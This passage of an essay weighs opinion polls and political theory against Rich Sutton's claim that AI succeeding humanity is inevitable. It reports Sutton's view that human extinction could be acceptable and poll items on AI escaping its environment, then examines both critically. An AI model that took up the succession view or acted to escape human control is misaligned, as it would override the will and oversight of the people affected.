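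The ratings also combine how bad respondents think an outcome would be with how likely they think it is. For example, 23% rated extinction a *bad* reason not to build superhuman AI. Few of them can have wanted humanity to die out, so they more likely thought extinction was unlikely or were confused by the "not" in the question. Most respondents also saw good reasons to build it, and 53% counted "expanding human capabilities and consciousness" among them. That reason is the closest match in these polls to Sutton's "augmented humans", and its support suggests that some people who would refuse to be replaced by AI might accept being changed by it.

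Polls about AI replacing workers measure opinions about jobs and AI companies, not whether people expect AI to replace humanity. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026) and YouGov, 78% thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to replace human workers, and 65% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

Some academic and policy researchers have asked people about the morality of creating AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. About 27% agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the benefits, and half disagreed. About 27% also agreed that humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of AI, while 44% disagreed. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) tested a statement by the investor Marc Andreessen that calls developing AI "a moral obligation", and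 voters split 32% to 31%. Eom and colleagues had described AI to respondents with examples such as self-driving cars and apps that recommend music, and a person could approve of these but strongly object to AI replacing humans.

No representative poll appears to have asked whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay attacking the idea, says most people would find it appalling. That is plausible, but the essay cites no survey. It quotes Sutton as saying human extinction would "be OK" if humans really were holding the universe back, and nobody knows how many Americans would agree with him.

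Succession means that humans give up power, so questions about control are the best substitute for asking about succession directly. About eight in ten people want to keep AI under human control, but this doesn't show whether they object to giving up power as such or to the danger of doing so. Questions about extinction are a poorer substitute, because someone could fear a violent end and still welcome a peaceful succession, or think extinction by AI very unlikely and still consider replacement deeply wrong.

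In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, the psychologists Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) found that 78% of 183 Americans said human extinction would be bad. They then studied why, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Most British participants ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity as second, and one that kills everyone as the worst. When asked which step down was worse, only 23% of this group chose the step from 80% to everyone, although it is the one that ends humanity's future. The rest seemed to be thinking mainly of the number of deaths.

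Other participants read altered versions. When the catastrophe made people unable to have children instead of killing them, 47% said the last step was worse. When the researchers told participants that the future would be long and happy as long as some people survived, 77% said so. In an American repeat of the experiment, the figures were 19% for the original version, 29% for sterilisation and 67% for the happy future, though the increase from 19% to 29% could have been due to chance.

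A peaceful succession would remove the deaths that most participants focused on, but they might still object to it. Participants compared the sizes of two losses, which doesn't show whether they found either acceptable. The experiment also left out AI successors, which might preserve human knowledge and culture. In the version with the happy future, participants read that extinction would destroy all of that knowledge and culture.

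Coleman and colleagues included a neutral option, and fewer people called extinction bad, with 69% and 66% doing so in two American samples and 70% in a Chinese one. Between 21% and 27% thought it neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% thought it good. These online samples of 143 to 251 people were too small and unrepresentative to estimate national opinion, but they show some of the reasons people think extinction is bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. AI successors might continue the progress, but whether they could satisfy the duty to future generations depends on whether people would count them as descendants. A gradual change might spare people the pain, but participants on average considered extinction bad even without suffering.

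A researcher could test this directly by describing two futures in which humanity gradually dies out without anyone being killed, one where nothing replaces it and one where conscious AI carries on human knowledge and culture. If people judged the two equally bad, their objection would be to the loss of humanity itself, and better successors would not remove it.

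## Whether the majorities amount to a collective will

Anyone who wants to use these polls against Sutton has to get from a set of percentages to a statement about what humanity wants. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. A stable majority opposes building superintelligence now.
2. The people in that majority oppose the same thing.
3. Their opinion is informed, and the issue matters to them.
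4. The majority extends beyond the United States.
5. A preference held by most of a group can count as the will of the group.

If all five hold, humanity has a collective will about superintelligence, meaning a preference that belongs to the group as a whole and not just to many of its members. Sutton's premise that there is no consensus would then be false, at least on this question.

### Stable opposition to building it now

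In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 64% of adults opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions and 16% would have allowed it. If the survey overstated opposition by twice the average error Pew measured in opt-in samples, 52% would still have been opposed. A year later, Mousicos reported that 58% of registered voters were opposed, in answer to a different question.

Testing whether opinion is stable requires repeating the same question, not comparing answers to two different ones. Pew asks every year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Concern rose once, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has hardly moved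 during three years in which AI changed enormously.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five other surveys that used probability samples and found more negative than positive views of AI in each. In Quinnipiac's poll of March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse. Roser left out opt-in polls because they can be unreliable. In one of them, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the question to its probability panel.

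But the questions Roser compares are about AI in general, and someone who dislikes AI in daily life might still want a superintelligence that cures diseases. The surveys with the best samples have mostly asked the vaguer questions. Still, the results of both kinds of survey lean the same way, and the first premise is probably true of Americans.

### What the majority agrees on

The 30% who would never allow superhuman AI and the 34% who would wait for proof of safety want the same thing from AI companies today, but they would disagree once there was a scientific consensus that it was safe.

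People in these majorities probably have different reasons, but a prohibition can work without shared reasons. Religious and secular people, for example, support laws against murder on different grounds. The reasons matter when someone has to interpret the prohibition. A person who fears extinction might accept a system that experts had shown to be harmless, while a person who thinks it wrong for AI to replace humanity would not.

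So the second premise is true now but not in the long run. At most, the majority could be said to will that nobody builds superintelligence yet.

### How much people care

Jain reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, a political magazine, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. They make up about nine in ten of those who expect extinction. Only about a third of the voters who named AI expect extinction, so most of them must have another reason, perhaps jobs.

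The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Someone who can't pay the rent may rank prices and health care first and still care a good deal about the issue they rank third. AI also ranks higher when pollsters ask about concerns further in the future. In a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026).

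When voters give an issue low priority, politicians have little reason to act on the majority's view, and that view is harder to interpret. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular but gave little sign of how much ending it would hurt Republicans politically until the Supreme Court did so in 2022. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that AI will likewise need a crisis before voters give it priority. With superintelligence, a crisis might come too late to help.

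Voters who already care about the issue have no obvious party to vote for. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI.

### How much people know

The evidence that the opinion is informed is even weaker. In a British survey by the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, 40% of adults said they had not known that leading AI laboratories were trying to create superintelligence. Many respondents were evidently giving an opinion on a project they had just heard of.

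More information might not strengthen the opposition. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people who scored well on a knowledge test were more opposed, though the test partly measured familiarity with AI's dangers. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found the reverse in many countries. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39% were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

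In 2025, Pew found that 56% of AI experts but only 17% of the American public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The experts work in the field, so they may be better informed or may just like what they do. The two groups were closer on policy, with majorities of both worried that the government would regulate AI too little. The gap in their enthusiasm about AI therefore doesn't imply an equal gap over whether to restrain it.

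Deliberative polling is a way to find out what people would think if they had studied a question. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the method. Organisers first poll a random sample. They then give the participants balanced briefing papers, have them talk in small moderated groups and let them question experts who disagree with each other. Afterwards the participants answer the same questions again. A control group answers without deliberating, which shows how much opinion would have shifted anyway.

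The random sample matters as much as the discussion. Peace Magazine's *The Magic Elixer of Democracy* describes a small group of volunteers who met to discuss the existential risks of AI and realised that, because they had chosen to come, they could not speak for the "will of the people".

Several deliberative projects have dealt with AI, mostly the kind already in use. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado in October 2025 to discuss a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. The following month, the lab asked 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents. For the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, more than 6,000 people in 70 countries discussed how they live with AI and whether they trust it. In French-speaking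 Switzerland, 40 citizens wrote the 20 proposals in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

No deliberative poll appears to have asked a random sample whether anyone should build superintelligence. Such a poll could show whether the 34% who would wait for proof of safety would still do so after hearing about the medical benefits they might forgo, or how hard a prohibition would be to enforce. It might also change the views of the 16% whose answers were ambiguous. Until someone runs one, the third premise is unproven, and the salience figures count against it.

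### Opinion outside the United States

Britain has the best data on superintelligence outside the United States. YouGov has polled there for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that in October 2023, 60% believed public policy should prevent superintelligent AI from emerging. Its *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that in January 2025, 60% of 2,344 adults supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans. The wording changed, but the two results suggest British opinion is about as steady as American opinion.

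In the 2025 poll, 75% would prohibit AI that could break out of its environment, 15 points more than would prohibit AI smarter than humans. So at least 15% of the British public would ban AI that could escape but didn't support banning AI smarter than humans. These people seem to object to losing control.

ControlAI chose the policies that respondents judged, but the Center for Data Innovation's survey points in the same direction. Only 21% of British adults thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. Some of the remaining 79% presumably had no view rather than being opposed.

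Elsewhere, the large surveys are about AI in general, and they show milder attitudes. Poushter and colleagues' survey for Pew covered 25 countries in 2025. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. Concern was among the highest in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, where about half were more concerned than excited. Excitement was not the most common answer in any country. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which compiles surveys from more than 30 countries, finds the most optimism in Southeast Asia and more scepticism in North America and Europe.

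China is the most important gap in the polling. Pew's survey left it out, and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* notes that Public First did not poll there either. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* found that 80% of its respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, while 85% thought the government should regulate it. Students at top universities do not represent the Chinese public well, but their answers show that people can be optimistic about AI and still want it regulated.

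No pollster appears to have published a national survey on superintelligence itself in China or India, which together have more than a third of the world's people. The fourth premise therefore holds for Britain but is a guess for most of humanity. The guess is plausible, since distrust of superintelligence may be common even where people like AI, as it seems to be among Americans who use AI every day. But Pew's medians are a reason not to assume that the world feels as Americans do.

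### From a majority to a will

According to the fifth premise, if a worldwide poll found a majority, that majority would be humanity's will. Two eighteenth-century French-language writers give reasons to doubt this.

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished the "will of all", which is the sum of what people want for themselves, from the general will, which aims at the common interest. He thought that citizens voting on a law should ask whether it serves the common interest, not whether it suits them. If a translator opposes superintelligence to keep his job and an investor supports it to raise the value of her shares, both are expressing private wills, and adding up thousands of such answers gives only the will of all. Poll results don't show whether respondents were considering the common interest or their own. Asking "Should companies be allowed to build it?"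 comes closer to what Rousseau wanted than asking "How concerned are you?", which invites a private answer.

He also thought that a general will must belong to a political body. In his *Discourse on Political Economy* (1755) he wrote that the will of a state is general for its own members but only a particular will in relation to other states. On this view, even if every American opposed superintelligence, that would be the particular will of one state among nearly 200.

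Rousseau's standard is demanding, and real democracies don't check voters' motives before accepting a result. They can treat a majority vote as the people's decision because a constitution that most citizens accept gives it that status. Nobody has agreed to be bound by an opinion poll, which can only show the probable result of a vote that humanity has never set up.

The Marquis de Condorcet found a different difficulty in 1785, the kind of majority cycle that the AI Policy Institute's results happened to avoid. One could still arise among three voters who all want a conditional prohibition on superintelligence but disagree about who should judge whether it is safe:

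| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Scientists | Congress | United Nations |
| Ben | Congress | United Nations | Scientists |
| Chloe | United Nations | Scientists | Congress |

The voters prefer scientists to Congress, Congress to the United Nations, and the United Nations to scientists, each by two votes to one. The group therefore has no consistent collective preference, although each voter's ranking is sensible.

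The AI Policy Institute's coherent ranking of a ban, mandatory standards and no regulation can't rule out a cycle if someone adds a fourth option, such as a treaty with China. It also doesn't show that voters see the ranking as a joint decision.

A more general reason to expect coherence on the main question is that a permanent ban, a conditional prohibition and immediate development differ mainly in strictness. Someone who wants a permanent ban will usually prefer a conditional one to none, and someone who wants development now will prefer a conditional prohibition to a permanent one. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when people's preferences fall off in this way on either side of a favourite, majorities don't cycle and the median voter's position beats every other.

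Applied to the Future of Life Institute's figures, this makes conditional prohibition the winner. It would beat immediate development by 64% to 16%. It would also beat a permanent ban by 50% to 30%, because supporters of development would join those who want to wait for proof of safety. If the remaining fifth, who gave ambiguous answers or none, all sided with the permanent ban, the second contest would be a tie. These results are inferred from people's first choices, and nobody has polled the pairs directly. If they are right, Americans have about as coherent a preference on whether to build superintelligence as a majority can have, though they may have none on who should decide when it is safe.

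### Agreement and the power to act

If Sutton's premise means that people disagree, both the polls and Patel's reply in the interview bear on it. When Sutton asked about universal values, Patel said he didn't think there were any. But he said parents can raise honest children without first settling what true morality is, and people could give AI good values in the same way. Patel had already accepted that succession would happen, so he was arguing that people could steer it. The same reasoning would also apply to preventing it, because people who agree on little else can still agree on what they don't want.

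If the premise means that nobody has the authority to act for humanity, polls can't refute it. But Sutton concludes that succession is *inevitable*, which requires humanity to remain unable to coordinate until superintelligence is built. The lack of a common authority today doesn't show that humanity will never manage to act together.

Sutton also told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, because people want different futures and will fight over them. A prohibition would impose the majority's wish on those who want to build superintelligence, but building it would impose a far larger change on everyone else, and Sutton wants change to be voluntary.

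A defender of Sutton could accept what the polls seem to show and still say that it makes no difference, because only a handful of companies and governments can build superintelligence and it takes only one of them to do so. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, observes that even the heads of the leading laboratories can't simply agree to slow down. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for pacing the most advanced AI, but the US and Chinese governments each fear that restraint would give the other the lead.

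Landemore and Tang compare the situation to Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he fears that the others will. The stag represents development slow enough to be safe, and the hare represents a temporary lead.

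Staying in a stag hunt becomes riskier as the number of hunters grows. Suppose that a share of the stag is worth *s*, a hare is worth *h*, and a hunter who stays gets nothing if any other hunter deserts. If there are *n* hunters, and each of the others independently stays with probability *p*, then staying is worthwhile only when *p*ⁿ⁻¹ × *s* is greater than *h*. Suppose also that a share of the stag is worth twice as much as a hare and each hunter is 95% reliable. With two hunters, the chance that the other stays is 95%. With ten, the chance that all nine others stay is about 63%, which is still enough. With twenty, it is about 38%, so each hunter does better to go after a hare, although all of them would prefer the stag.

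Landemore and Tang's remedy is assurance, which requires a way to verify what each party is doing and a witness that all of them believe. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of laboratories and governments. Such an assembly could also supply some of what Rousseau thought a mere sum of opinions lacked. A witness too close to the leading powers would struggle to win trust, since Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that more people trust their own country to regulate AI than trust the United States or China.

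Assurance that others will hold back works only on parties that want everyone to hold back. A government that expects to control superintelligence and dominate its rivals may prefer to build it whatever the others do, and so may a developer who thinks it would be good for AI to succeed humanity. One such party with enough computing power would be enough to support Sutton's argument.

Critics of Sutton can reply that governments could agree on this one prohibition without settling how the world should be run. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that no state has an interest in an uncontrollable technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, as they come to see uncontrolled AI as more harmful.

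The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 suggests that humanity can agree on a single prohibition without a world government or a shared philosophy. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the treaty, which forbids developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, although they disagreed about how the world should be run. More than 180 states now belong to it.

The treaty did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it by secretly expanding its weapons programme after signing, until the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

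The world could survive that violation because the Soviet Union never used the weapons in a war. A superintelligence that escaped control might do its damage the first time anyone built one, so a prohibition would have to catch cheating early. Superintelligence is also more tempting than biological weapons. The United States had already decided in 1969 that it could do without those weapons, whereas companies and governments expect superintelligence to bring them wealth and power. Verification might be easier, however, because training the most advanced AI takes enormous data centres, which are harder to hide than a laboratory. That advantage would shrink if developers learned to build superintelligence with much less computing power. In ControlAI's 2025 poll, 76% of the British public supported monitoring large computing clusters.
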